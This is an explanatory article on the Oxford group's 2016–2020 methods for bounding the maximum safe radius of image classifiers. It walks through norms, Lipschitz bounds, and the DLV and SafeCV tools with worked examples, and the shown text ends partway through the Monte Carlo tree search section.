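# Proving and refuting the robustness of image classifiers: the Oxford work on safety verification and the maximum safe radius, 2016–2020

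## The problem: how far an image can change before its class does

An image classifier, nowadays usually a neural network, assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. It can be very accurate on ordinary photographs and still change its answer when someone alters a few pixels. Between 2016 and 2020, Marta Kwiatkowska's group at the University of Oxford, with colleagues at Liverpool and elsewhere, built a series of tools to measure how much a given image can be altered before its label changes. Some of the tools search for a small alteration that changes the label, while others try to prove that no alteration below a stated size can do so. Both kinds of tool give information about the image's *maximum safe radius* (MSR), which is the distance from that image to the nearest one that the network puts in a different class.

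### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A network receives an image as a list of numbers. A 28 × 28 greyscale image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 values, one per pixel. A 224 × 224 colour photograph has red, green and blue values for each pixel, or 150,528 in total. Researchers usually rescale the values to lie between 0 and 1, so an image α with n values is a point in the n-dimensional cube [0,1]ⁿ. For each class c, the network computes a confidence N(α, c) between 0 and 1. It assigns the image to the class with the highest confidence, written N(α).

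An adversarial example is an input that a network puts in a different class from a nearby input it classifies correctly. Biggio and colleagues (2013) and Szegedy and colleagues (2014) published early demonstrations. Kwiatkowska (2018) gave a later example in the talk *Safety verification for deep neural networks*. A network that had won a traffic-light recognition contest run by the dashcam company Nexar, with 95% accuracy on unseen images, mistook three red lights for green after a single pixel was changed in each image. Its confidence in "green" was 68%, 95% and 78%. Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017) concede in *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* that such examples are somewhat artificial, because a real car would also use other sensors.

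Whether two images are "close" is a human judgement. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, include that judgement in their definition of an adversarial example, which requires that a person give the original and the altered image the same label and that the network give them different ones. Because no tool can ask a person about every candidate image, in practice a small numerical distance is used instead. Anyone judging a result therefore needs to consider how well that distance matches human judgement.

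### Four ways to measure a change

Let δ be the list of differences between the altered image and the original, one entry per input value. Four distances are common, and the last column of the table shows each one for a change to three input values.

| Distance | What it measures | Formula | For δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of changed inputs | count of i with δᵢ ≠ 0 | 2 |
| L1 | sum of the changes | Σ \|δᵢ\| | 0.7 |
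| L2 | straight-line distance | √(Σ δᵢ²) | 0.5 |
| L∞ | largest single change | max \|δᵢ\| | 0.4 |

The one-pixel attack on the red light is very small in L0. In L∞ it may be about as large as a change can get, because Wicker and colleagues let their tool set a chosen pixel to the top or bottom of its range. A faint haze over the whole picture is small in L∞ but very large in L0. For colour images, the L0 distance also depends on whether an author counts changed pixels or changed input values, because each pixel holds three values.

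L0 is not strictly a norm, the mathematical term for a measure of length that obeys certain rules, although the papers call it one. Doubling every change should double a norm, but it doesn't affect L0, which counts the changed inputs. Huang and colleagues say in their survey that L0 fails the triangle inequality, but it satisfies that rule.

### The maximum safe radius

The images within distance d of α form a neighbourhood, or ball, around it. Wicker and colleagues define two kinds of safety for this ball. *Targeted* safety for a class c holds if the network assigns no image in the ball to c. *Non-targeted* safety, also called pointwise robustness, holds if every image in the ball keeps the original class. For a traffic-light classifier, preventing red lights from being classified as green might be more urgent than preventing confusion between red and amber. Non-targeted safety implies targeted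 safety for every other class, so it is harder to prove and easier to refute.

The maximum safe radius turns the yes-or-no property into a number:

MSR(α) = inf { ‖α′ − α‖ : α′ in [0,1]ⁿ and N(α′) ≠ N(α) }

Here ‖α′ − α‖ is the chosen distance, and "inf" (infimum) means the smallest value, or the limit that the values approach if none is smallest. Restricting α′ to images that the network assigns to one class c gives the targeted version, and the non-targeted radius is the smallest of the targeted ones. The formula compares the network's class for α′ with its class for α. A tool will therefore still run on an image that the network misclassifies, and the result then measures how stable the mistake is.

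Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, define the radius as above, by the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, define it as the radius of the largest ball in which the class never changes. The two definitions give the same number for L1, L2 and L∞, but can differ by one for L0, because L0 distances are whole numbers. If changing a particular set of three pixels alters the class but changing any two does not, the nearest adversarial example is at distance 3. The algorithm of Ruan and colleagues returns 2, the largest number of pixels that can be changed without ever altering the class. L0 figures from the group's papers are therefore directly comparable only when they use the same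 definition.

Other authors had already defined the same quantity under other names. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) call the L2 version the robustness of the classifier at a point. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (2016) calls the number "pointwise robustness", a term the Oxford papers use for the yes-or-no property.

All of this concerns one image. To describe a network over a whole test set, Ruan and colleagues average the radii, which combines how often the network fails within a given distance with how badly it fails when it does. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* measures the two separately, because a network can be robust on most inputs and occasionally fail severely.

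### A linear classifier worked by hand

For a simple enough classifier, the problem can be solved by hand. For example, an "image" might consist of two values, x and y, and a classifier might compute the score 3x + 4y − 2, answering "A" if the score is positive and "B" if it is negative. At the point (0.2, 0.1) the score is 0.6 + 0.4 − 2 = −1, so the classifier answers B. The score must rise by 1 to reach the line 3x + 4y = 2, where the class changes.

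How much the score can rise for a given amount of change depends on how one measures the change:

- In L∞, a budget of r allows both values to rise by r, and the score gains 3r + 4r = 7r. The radius is 1/7, about 0.143, and the nearest boundary point is about (0.343, 0.243).
- In L2, the best move is straight at the line, in the direction (3, 4). The score gains r√(3² + 4²) = 5r. The radius is 1/5 = 0.2, reached at (0.32, 0.26).
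- In L1, it pays to spend the whole budget on y, which has the larger weight. The score gains 4r. The radius is 1/4 = 0.25, reached at (0.2, 0.35).

Changing y alone is enough, so the L0 distance to the nearest adversarial example is 1. For L1, L2 and L∞, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the general rule that the radius is the absolute value of the score divided by the dual norm of the weight vector. The dual norm is L1 for an L∞ radius, L2 for an L2 radius and L∞ for an L1 radius. With more than two classes, one applies the rule to the score difference between the current class and each rival, and the smallest result is the non-targeted radius.

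The same classifier at the same point thus has a radius of 0.143 in L∞, 0.2 in L2 and 0.25 in L1, so a radius is meaningful only when its distance is stated. The choice of distance can also reverse which of two classifiers is more robust. A second classifier with the score 5x − 2 also gives −1 at (0.2, 0.1), and its radius is 0.2 in all three distances. It is more robust than the first in L∞, equally robust in L2 and less robust in L1.

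### Upper bounds from attacks, lower bounds from proofs

Deep networks have no such formula. The images that share a label no longer form a region with flat sides. For L0, Ruan and colleagues proved that computing the radius exactly is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm. Usually one can compute only a lower and an upper bound on the true radius.

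Suppose an attack finds an image at distance u that the network labels differently. The nearest adversarial example cannot be farther away than this one, so the MSR is at most u. Anyone with the network can check this bound by running the network on the image and measuring the distance. But the attack may have missed a closer adversarial example. In the linear example, an attack that changes only x has to raise it by 1/3. This gives a correct L2 upper bound of 0.333, which is two thirds larger than the MSR.

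The DeepFool attack searches for a small perturbation that changes a real network's label. It replaces the network near the current image with a linear approximation, uses the linear formula to move the image to the approximate boundary, and repeats from there until the label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who developed the attack, note that it is greedy and not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) addresses this by building on the attack to find smaller ones.

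Different attacks can give very different estimates of the same network's robustness. In their 2015 experiments, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the average L2 perturbation each attack produced as a fraction of the image's L2 length. For one small MNIST network, DeepFool gave 0.2, and the older fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, gave 1.0. For GoogLeNet, a large network for photographs, the figures were 0.0019 and 0.047. Judged by the older attack alone, GoogLeNet would have seemed about 25 times as robust as DeepFool showed it to be. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the older method, which changes every input value by the same amount and isn't designed to keep the L2 distance small.

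Proving that the MSR is at least l requires showing that every image within distance l keeps the class, and for L1, L2 and L∞ there are infinitely many such images. If the proof fails beyond l, an adversarial example does not necessarily exist there, since the method may be too crude to go further. Similarly, Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018) note in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* that heuristic attacks may find adversarial examples efficiently, but their failure does not establish that there are none. Kwiatkowska calls the search for adversarial examples falsification and the attempt to rule them out verification.

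The two bounds are sometimes enough to settle whether a classifier meets a robustness requirement. Suppose the class must not change anywhere within L2 distance 0.1 of the image. A lower bound of 0.12 proves this, and an upper bound of 0.08 refutes it. A lower bound of 0.05 with an upper bound of 0.3 does neither. In their L0 work, Ruan and colleagues also report the midpoint of the two bounds as an estimate, with half the gap as its maximum error, so bounds of 2 and 6 pixels become 4 ± 2. The true value is guaranteed to lie in this interval, but there is no reason to think the midpoint is more likely than any other value in it.

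### Lipschitz constants, soundness and completeness

Much of the group's work gets its lower bounds from a limit on how fast the network's output can change. In the linear example, moving a distance r in L2 changes the score by at most 5r. The 5 is a Lipschitz constant. In general, a function f has Lipschitz constant K if, for every pair of inputs,

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ K ‖x₁ − x₂‖

The smallest K that works is the best Lipschitz constant. Like the radius, it depends on the distance used. For the score 3x + 4y − 2, it is 5 in L2, 7 in L∞ and 4 in L1.

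A Lipschitz constant K for the score directly gives a safe radius. In the example, the score has to change by 1 before the class changes, so no point closer than 1/K can have a different class. With K = 5, this gives the exact L2 radius, 0.2. If we know only that K is at most 10, we get 0.1, which is still safe but underestimates the network's robustness. If we wrongly assume that K is 2, we get 0.5, and the proof is invalid because the ball of that radius contains points of the other class.

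The same reasoning applies to confidences. Suppose a network gives its top class 0.9 and the runner-up 0.1, and no confidence can change by more than 4 per unit of distance. The lead of 0.8 then shrinks by at most 8 per unit, so the class cannot change at any distance below 0.1. Szegedy and colleagues had shown that several common types of network layer have a Lipschitz constant, and that an upper limit on it can be calculated from the layer's learned weights. Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska extended the result to softmax, sigmoid and hyperbolic tangent layers, so the method could be applied to most image classifiers of the time.

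A verifier, a program that decides whether a region is safe, is *sound* if it never labels an unsafe region safe, and *complete* if it always reaches the right answer eventually. The cautious calculation with K = 10 is sound but incomplete. The ball of L2 radius 0.15 is safe, since the true radius is 0.2, but the calculation only proves safety up to radius 0.1, so it returns "unknown". A program that runs an attack for a minute and prints "safe" if it finds nothing is unsound.

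A method can also be unsound in less obvious ways. The survey by Huang and colleagues discusses CLEVER, a metric that estimates a Lipschitz constant by sampling the network's gradients at many points and extrapolating to the largest gradient. Ian Goodfellow objected that this yields only a statistical approximation to a lower bound, and Huang and colleagues accept that the method has a soundness problem. Completeness may be worth little in practice, because a complete method can take too long to finish. Ruan and colleagues prove that their L0 bounds meet in finite time, but add that the time may be impractical for large networks.

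### The tools and their dates

The group published five tools, listed here by the date of the first preprint.

- DLV, October 2016, which searches a region layer by layer. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2017) published *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* at the Computer Aided Verification conference (CAV).
- SafeCV, October 2017, which uses image features to look for close adversarial examples. Wicker and colleagues presented it in 2018 at TACAS, a conference on tools for analysing systems.
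- L0-TRE, April 2018, which bounds the number of changed pixels. Ruan, Wu and colleagues presented it in 2019 at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), under the name DeepTRE.
- DeepGO, May 2018, which applies global optimisation. Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska presented it at IJCAI the same year.
- DeepGame, July 2018, which computes bounds on the radius by way of a two-player game. Wu and colleagues published the journal version in *Theoretical Computer Science* in 2020.

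## Searching a region layer by layer: the DLV tool

DLV (Deep Learning Verification) searches for adversarial examples by altering values inside a network as well as in the image. Huang and colleagues wanted the search to serve as a proof too. If DLV tried every permitted alteration and the class never changed, the region around the image would be safe. They proved that this works under certain conditions, but their experiments on images did not meet those conditions. The adversarial examples that DLV found still give upper bounds on the MSR, but its "safe" verdicts do not establish lower bounds.

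A network computes its answer in layers. Layer 0 holds the image, each later layer computes a new list of numbers from the list before it, and the last layer holds the network's confidence in each class. The numbers an image produces in a layer are its *activations*, and each position in the list is a *dimension*. In the MNIST network that Huang and colleagues tested, the image has 784 dimensions and the first hidden layer has 21,632.

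The researchers searched hidden layers because each layer is commonly thought to turn the image into a form in which the classes are easier to separate. If so, a few well-chosen changes deep in the network might reach a class boundary sooner than changes to a few pixels. They report that, in networks with thousands of dimensions, DLV could often find an adversarial example quickly by considering only a dozen dimensions of a hidden layer.

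### Choosing a region and manipulations

The user picks a starting layer, the number of dimensions to vary, a step size s and a number of steps m. DLV then selects the dimensions whose activations lie farthest from the layer's average, on the theory that these hold the most explicit information about the image. The region consists of all activations in which each selected dimension stays within s × m of its original value and every other dimension is unchanged.

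A manipulation moves each selected dimension up by s, down by s, or not at all, and must move at least one. Two selected dimensions therefore allow 3² − 1 = 8 manipulations, and five allow 242. Users can also define their own manipulations to imitate scratches, bad camera angles or weather.

The method assumes that a person would give everything in the region the same label as the original image. For pixels this is the usual human judgement about closeness, but it is harder to interpret for hidden layers. The blog post *Thoughts on “Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks”*, which appeared soon after the preprint in 2016, raises the question of how a human observer could tell whether a list of activations is close to what it should be. Huang and colleagues do not offer a test for this.

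### Ladders and minimal manipulations

DLV explores the region by applying manipulations one after another, each to the result of the last, until the next step would leave the region. Huang and colleagues call such a sequence a *ladder*. If two successive points on a ladder have different classes, the region is not safe.

The ladders together form a tree, with the original activations at the root and one branch for each manipulation at every point. For an exhaustive search, the tree must follow every permitted branch. Each manipulation spans a box with its start and end points at opposite corners, and together these boxes must also cover the whole region. If no ladder in such a tree shows a class change, the network is safe *with respect to the manipulations*.

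This is a weaker property than pointwise robustness, because DLV tests only the corners of the boxes. For example, a single dimension might range from 0 to 1, with class A below 0.4, B between 0.4 and 0.6, and A above 0.6. A step of 1 tests only the two ends and misses B, while a step of 0.5 also tests the middle and finds it.

Huang and colleagues call a manipulation *minimal* if no point along the way has a class that differs from the classes at both ends. In the example, the step of 1 is not minimal and the steps of 0.5 are. Two theorems then connect the ladder search to robustness:

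- If every point in the region has the original class, the ladder search finds no class change, whatever the manipulations.
- If the ladder search finds no class change and all the manipulations are minimal, every point in the region has the original class.

The first holds because the ladders visit only points in the region. For the second, suppose the original class is A and some point in the region has class B. The boxes cover the region, so this point lies in one of them. Because the manipulation is minimal, the point shares its class with at least one of the manipulation's two tested ends, so that end has class B. The ladder from the original to that end goes from class A to class B, and an exhaustive search would have recorded the change.

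In practice, however, nobody can check whether a step is minimal. The check requires knowing which classes occur inside the step's box, which is what the verification was supposed to determine. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the check is generally intractable for deep networks.

They rely instead on the fact that digital images are discrete. A pixel value is a whole number from 0 to 255, so a search that moves one value at a time cannot skip an image. Such a search would be a proof, but it is impractical because there are too many images to test. If each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit may move by one value in either direction, there are up to 3⁷⁸⁴ images, or about 10³⁷⁴. The argument also applies only to pixels. Activations in hidden layers are not whole numbers, so a step of 1 there could skip an image with a different class.

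### Refining the search in the next layer

When a search finds no class change, DLV moves one layer deeper and searches again. The new region and manipulations must satisfy two rules. First, the new region, mapped back to the previous layer, must cover the whole previous region. Second, each manipulation in the previous layer must have a chain of manipulations in the new layer that leads to the same result. Huang and colleagues call the second rule *refinement by layer*.

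They prove that if both rules hold, safety under the deeper layer's manipulations implies safety under the previous layer's. Going deeper then keeps all the earlier tests and usually adds more. DLV continues until it finds a class change, reaches the output layer or runs out of time.

DLV uses Z3 to find a region and step sizes that satisfy the rules. Z3 is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. DLV writes the rules as such conditions and adjusts the region and steps until Z3 can satisfy them.

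In practice, the exact version of the second rule produced steps so small that there were too many points to test. DLV therefore uses a looser rule, refinement *with precision ε*. A chain no longer has to land exactly on the point that the earlier manipulation reached. That point only has to lie in the box between two successive steps of the chain, and those steps may be at most ε apart in L2 distance.

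For example, suppose a manipulation in one layer leads to the value 0.5 in the next. Under the exact rule, the new steps must land on 0.5. Under the looser rule with ε = 0.2, steps that land on 0.4 and 0.6 are enough. If the class differs at 0.5 but not at 0.4 or 0.6, the deeper search misses it, so a safe verdict in one layer no longer implies a safe verdict in the layer before. In the image experiments, Huang and colleagues set ε to 1.0, which was also the step size in the first layer they searched.

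### From altered activations back to an image

For each list of altered activations, DLV has to find the class and, if the class has changed, an image that produces those activations. It works backwards through the network, computing in each layer a list of values that would produce the list in the layer above. Z3 does this for layers built from piecewise linear functions such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Sigmoid functions have a direct inverse. Several images may produce the same activations, but DLV can use any of them, because the rest of the network receives only the activations and so gives all of these images the same class. DLV then runs the network on the recovered image to find its class.

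A misclassification that DLV reports is therefore one that the network really makes, but the misclassified image is not always guaranteed to be close to the original. A class change in a hidden layer counts as an adversarial example only if some image within the original region of pixels produces those activations. If the search starts in a hidden layer and no region of pixels is specified, Huang and colleagues suggest checking only whether some image produces the activations and has a different class. That image could be any distance from the original, so anyone who wants an upper bound on the MSR has to measure the distance.

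Rounding can also undo a misclassification that a solver has found, because the solver returns real numbers and a stored image needs whole pixel values. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) reviewed 35 testing and verification methods and found that 34 of them search among real-valued images. Only five of those 34, including DLV, take rounding into account.

### Splitting one search into many

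An exhaustive search over many dimensions is infeasible even with coarse steps. For MNIST, Huang and colleagues let DLV vary up to 150 dimensions by one step in either direction. Each dimension can then take three values, which gives 3¹⁵⁰ combinations, or about 4 × 10⁷¹.

DLV avoids this by dividing the selected dimensions into small, non-overlapping groups called *features* and assuming that the features are independent. It can then manipulate one feature at a time, in any order. With five dimensions per feature, the 150 dimensions form 30 features with 3⁵ = 243 combinations each, or 7,290 in all. Huang and colleagues give the general form, in which one problem of size 2^(d₁ + … + dₘ) becomes m problems of sizes 2^(d₁), …, 2^(dₘ), where dᵢ is the number of dimensions in feature i.

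They defend the assumption by arguing that one can treat a dog's eyes and ears as separate features of a picture, and that features become more explicit, and so more independent, in hidden layers. But DLV groups dimensions by how far their activations lie from the layer's average, not by whether they represent eyes or ears. Even if eyes and ears vary independently from one dog to the next, the network's classification may depend on their combination. The class might change only when a dimension in one feature rises while a dimension in another falls, and a search that tries the two features separately will not find this.

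How much of the region DLV explores also depends on the search mode. *Single-path* search manipulates the features one after another in a fixed order, so it follows one route through the region. *Multi-path* search follows many routes, which makes it more likely to find a combination of manipulations that changes the classification but takes more computation. The group first used Monte Carlo tree search, which samples routes and favours the promising ones, in its next tool, SafeCV.

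### An example with two inputs

Huang and colleagues illustrate the procedure on a network small enough to draw. It classifies points in the plane as above or below a curve. It has three hidden layers of 20 dimensions each, was trained on 5,000 sample points, and is more than 99% accurate.

DLV starts at the point (3.59, 1.11) in the input layer, with a step of 1 in each direction. The region is the square from 2.59 to 4.59 horizontally and from 0.11 to 2.11 vertically. The eight manipulations lead to its four corners and the midpoints of its four sides, so DLV has nine points to test, including the original.

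All nine tested points have the same class, so the network is safe with respect to these manipulations. But the curve passes between the tested points, and the network assigns some other points in the square to the other class. The manipulations are therefore not minimal, and it would be wrong to conclude at this stage that the whole region is safe.

DLV then moves to the first hidden layer. It selects dimensions 17 and 19 of the 20 and computes a region that allows dimension 17 to move by 3.6 in either direction and dimension 19 by 3.52. Mapped back to the plane, the new test points differ from the original nine, and one of them has the other class, so DLV reports an adversarial example.

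The example shows that searching a hidden layer can expose an error that a coarse search of the inputs missed, but it does not show that the hidden layer was necessary. Halving the step in the input layer would have given 25 test points instead of nine, and one of those might also have revealed the change. Halving the step takes little computation with two inputs but a great deal with 784. The reason to search deeper layers is the hope that the extra points will fall where the network is most likely to change its answer.

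### The experiments on images

In the image experiments of 2016 and 2017, Huang and colleagues ran DLV on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. They tested networks for three standard collections: MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). The ImageNet network was VGG16, a well-known model from a 2014 competition. In the starting layer, each feature had five dimensions, and each selected dimension could move up or down by 1 in a single step.

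| Network | Learned parameters | Starting layer | Dimensions selected, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 600,810 | 1 | 150 of 21,632 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,250,858 | 1 | 500 |
| VGG16 | 138,357,544 | 2 | 20,000 of 3,211,264 |

For most of the MNIST digits tested, DLV found a class change after altering fewer than 100 dimensions of the first hidden layer, and for some after fewer than 30. A search took up to several minutes. In other runs, limited to 40 dimensions, DLV worked through every layer to the output, found no class change and declared the network safe for the chosen regions and manipulations.

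DLV's verdict on an image can depend on how many dimensions the tool may alter. Huang and colleagues raised that number from 25 to 145, in steps of 20, for one CIFAR-10 image. The image was "safe" up to 125 dimensions, but at 145 the network classified it as a truck. Across the CIFAR-10 images, finding an adversarial example took between a few seconds and 20 minutes. Huang and colleagues note that people can see the changes in these images, although the network can still misclassify them.

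They tested DLV on VGG16 with two photographs of street signs. For one, DLV altered 6,346 dimensions of the second layer, about 0.2% of the total, and the network classified the altered sign as a bird house. For the other, it altered up to 20,000 dimensions, found no class change and reported the image safe. Other adversarial examples for VGG16 include a boxer classified as a Rhodesian ridgeback and a Great Pyrenees classified as a kuvasz. The Great Pyrenees and the kuvasz are both large white dogs that many people would also confuse. All of these count equally as class changes, so it is useful to look at the images behind a result as well as the number of changes.

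Huang and colleagues also applied DLV to the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), this time with multi-path search. In one of the adversarial examples, the network classified a stop sign as a speed limit sign. This error is more relevant to self-driving cars than the bird house error.

Finally, they compared DLV with two attacks on 500 MNIST images: the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and the Jacobian saliency map attack (JSMA), which estimates which pixels most influence the classifier's output and changes only those. DLV used single-path search in the first hidden layer. Its success rate rose when it could alter more dimensions, but the adversarial examples it found were then farther from the originals on average. JSMA's were closer than DLV's, although multi-path search found a closer adversarial example than JSMA on a single MNIST digit. The comparison measures how well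 each method attacks. All three produce upper bounds on the MSR, and for that purpose DLV had no clear advantage over JSMA, which is not a verification method.

### What a "safe" verdict covers

The MNIST result for 40 dimensions is the most complete one that Huang and colleagues report, because DLV reached the output layer. In the first hidden layer, DLV found no class change when it altered at most 40 selected dimensions, each by exactly 1 up or down, along one path through the features. Those 40 dimensions are less than 0.2% of the layer. The result does not cover the other 21,592 dimensions, steps smaller than 1, or combinations of features that the path did not visit.

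It also doesn't translate simply into pixels. The layer's size, 26 × 26 × 32, is consistent with a design that applies 32 filters to every 3 × 3 patch of the image. A pixel away from the edge belongs to nine such patches, so changing it can alter 9 × 32 = 288 activations. A region in which only 40 activations may change therefore excludes most one-pixel changes. As a result, an image can be "safe" in DLV's sense even though an adversarial example exists at an L0 distance of 1.

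The same holds for VGG16 on a larger scale. The 20,000 selected dimensions are 0.6% of the second layer. If each can stay unchanged or move one step in either direction, they have about 10⁹⁵⁴² combinations, whereas trying every combination within each of the 4,000 features would take fewer than a million tests. Those tests support a conclusion about all the combinations only under the independence assumption.

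In a blog post, *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) credited DLV with reaching far larger networks than the earliest verifier, which could only handle networks with fewer than a dozen hidden units. But they wrote that DLV cannot give an absolute guarantee because it treats only some of the hidden units as relevant to an input, so it could miss an adversarial example that works through one of the others.

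Another objection concerned the gaps between test points. In *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a competing verifier, Katz, Barrett and colleagues observe that when DLV finds no counterexample, the result holds only if the finite set of tested points correctly represents the infinite region. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey of verification methods, also warns that this kind of sampling can miss violations. The two-input example supports both points, because its nine test points failed to represent the square.

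Other authors describe DLV as much stronger than this. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) calls the method sound and complete, and adds that it scales to networks with more than a hundred million parameters. The later survey by Huang and colleagues says that the framework is guaranteed to find a misclassification if one exists. These claims have a basis in different parts of the original paper, but no single run had both the guarantee and the scale. The guarantee comes from the theorem about minimal manipulations and exhaustive search. The parameter count comes from the VGG16 runs, where the search was not exhaustive and nobody had shown the manipulations to be minimal.

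*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a survey that reimplements many of the early verifiers, gives a more exact account, describing the original DLV as complete, and as sound when the search tree is minimal. Completeness here matches the theorem that a truly safe region never produces a class change, so DLV will not raise a false alarm about such a region. But its safe verdict is guaranteed only if the tree is minimal, which nobody can check.

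The reimplementation in that survey deals with the problem by separating the proof from the search. Working layer by layer, it first computes an interval for each dimension that contains every value the permitted images can produce. If the output intervals rule out a change of class, it reports that the property holds. Otherwise it samples the hidden layers for counterexamples, as DLV does, but does not report the region safe if it finds none. This version is sound because it relies only on the intervals to prove safety, but it is incomplete because the intervals may be too wide to settle the question even when the region is safe.

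Running time limits the original method as much as logic does. Huang and colleagues say in their conclusion that DLV can find adversarial examples within seconds when it works with few dimensions, but that verification takes time exponential in the number of features and is prohibitive for larger images. Treating features as independent replaces one large search with several small ones, but this works only if the features do not interact. Ruling out interactions requires trying the features in combination, and the number of combinations also grows exponentially.

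Repeating the experiments requires the exact settings as well as the network and the image, since the verdict on the CIFAR-10 example changed between 125 and 145 dimensions. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues released their code as *DLV (Deep Learning Verification)*, which keeps these settings in a single configuration file. The program requires Python 2.7 and version 1.2.2 of the Keras library, both long out of date, so a rerun today would first require rebuilding the 2017 software environment.

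## Finding a close adversarial example through image features: the SafeCV tool

DLV needs a network's weights to search its hidden layers, but SafeCV, which Wicker and colleagues released a year later, doesn't. It changes some pixels, runs the network on the result and checks the output. Anyone who can query a classifier can therefore test it this way, even if the manufacturer keeps the weights secret. Researchers call such methods *black-box*, and methods that use the weights *white-box*.

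A white-box attack can use the network's weights to calculate which pixels most affect the output. An earlier black-box method queries the network many times, trains a substitute network on the answers and attacks the substitute with a white-box method. SafeCV works on the original network directly, without using its weights. It chooses which pixels to change from the image itself, assuming that the parts that stand out to a person also matter to the network.

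### Keypoints and the pixel map

SafeCV finds these parts with SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), a method that David Lowe published in 1999 and that uses no neural network. SIFT blurs the image by increasing amounts and takes the difference between successive copies, which leaves only detail of a particular size. It then halves the resolution and repeats this to find larger details. A pixel that is lighter or darker than all its neighbours, both at its own scale and at the adjacent ones, becomes a *keypoint*. SIFT picks out spots such as a lit lamp in a dark traffic-light housing. SIFT tends to find the same keypoints after someone shifts, rotates or resizes the picture.

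SafeCV uses four numbers for each keypoint i: its coordinates xᵢ and yᵢ, its size sᵢ, and its response strength rᵢ, which reflects how consistently the keypoint shows up across scales. The keypoints alone do not cover every pixel. SafeCV therefore centres a bell curve (a Gaussian) on each one, with a width set by the keypoint's size, and combines the curves into a probability map called a *Gaussian mixture*:

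P(x, y) = Σᵢ φᵢ gᵢ(x) hᵢ(y), with φᵢ = rᵢ / Σⱼ rⱼ

Here gᵢ is the horizontal bell curve of keypoint i, hᵢ is the vertical one, and φᵢ is the keypoint's share of the total strength. Pixels near strong keypoints have the highest probabilities, but every pixel has a nonzero probability.

This is the standard formula for a mixture, but Wicker and colleagues multiply the weighted curves together instead of adding them, in both the preprint and the published version. Suppose an image has two keypoints of equal size, at (10, 10) and (30, 30), with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The sum has a peak at each keypoint, with the first three times as high as the second, while the product has a single peak at (20, 20), where there is no keypoint. The weights also have no effect on the shape of the product, because they only multiply the whole map by a constant.

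The horizontal and vertical curves of each keypoint have to be multiplied before summing over the keypoints, as in the formula above. Only replacing the product sign with a sum is not enough, because the paper combines the curves for each direction separately. Multiplying the two directions' sums would put 37.5% of the probability around (10, 30) and (30, 10), which are not keypoints either.

The mistake is probably only in the printed formula. In their appendix, Wicker and colleagues describe drawing a keypoint according to its weight and then a pixel from that keypoint's curves, which gives the correct mixture. They also call a keypoint's size the variance of its curve in the text, but use it as the standard deviation in the formula.

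### A game between two players

Wicker and colleagues describe the search as a game in which two players take turns. Player I picks a keypoint, and player II then picks some pixels and chooses whether to raise or lower their values. In the general definition, each chosen value changes by a fixed amount τ, but in the experiments player II changed one pixel per turn and set its values to the top or bottom of their range.

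A game ends when the network assigns the image to the target class (or to any wrong class, if the test is non-targeted), or when the image gets farther than a chosen distance d from the original. The reward is 1 divided by the final distance, so an adversarial example four changes away gets 0.25 and one ten changes away gets 0.1. Under the paper's definition, a game that ends by going beyond d also gets a reward, but always less than 1/d, so any adversarial example within the limit scores higher. In the preprint, the distance could include an extra term for how much the keypoint map had changed, as a rough measure of what a person would notice, but the published version drops this term.

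Player I always tries to maximise the reward. Player II can play in one of three ways, and the best keypoint depends on which way Player II plays. For example, suppose keypoint A leads to an adversarial example at distance 2 or 10, depending on the pixel, and keypoint B leads to one at distance 4 or 5.

- A *cooperative* player II picks the pixel that gives the highest reward. Player I should choose A, and the result is 2.
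- An *adversarial* player II picks the pixel that gives the lowest reward. Keypoint A would now lead to 10, so player I should choose B, and the result is 5.
- A *random* player II, which the paper calls "nature", draws the pixel from the probability map and the direction by chance. If the two pixels are equally likely, A has an average reward of 0.3 and B has 0.225, so player I should choose A.

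In the random case, A is the better choice even though its average distance is 6 and B's is only 4.5. The reward is the inverse of the distance, so a chance of a very close adversarial example raises the average reward a lot.

Only the cooperative game is a search for the maximum safe radius. Because its two players share the same aim, they can reach any combination of the permitted changes, so their best possible result is the nearest adversarial example that those changes can produce. A nearer one may exist that needs an intermediate pixel value, which the experiments did not allow. The adversarial game measures how close player I can get by controlling only the choice of keypoint. Wicker and colleagues used the cooperative version in their experiments.

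### Monte Carlo tree search

The possible games form a tree, with the original image at the root and a branch for every move. Wicker and colleagues estimate its size at roughly 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, positions for MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, and 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, for ImageNet photographs. No program can visit them all, so SafeCV uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique from game-playing programs that explores the more promising branches in greater depth. It stores the number of visits to each position it has added to the tree and the total reward from games that passed through that position. The search repeats four steps.

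1. *Selection.* Starting at the root, the search moves down the tree until it reaches a position whose branches it has not yet explored. At each position it takes the branch j with the highest value of r̄ⱼ + √(2 ln n / nⱼ). Here r̄ⱼ is the branch's average reward so far, nⱼ is its number of visits, and n is the number of visits to the position above it.
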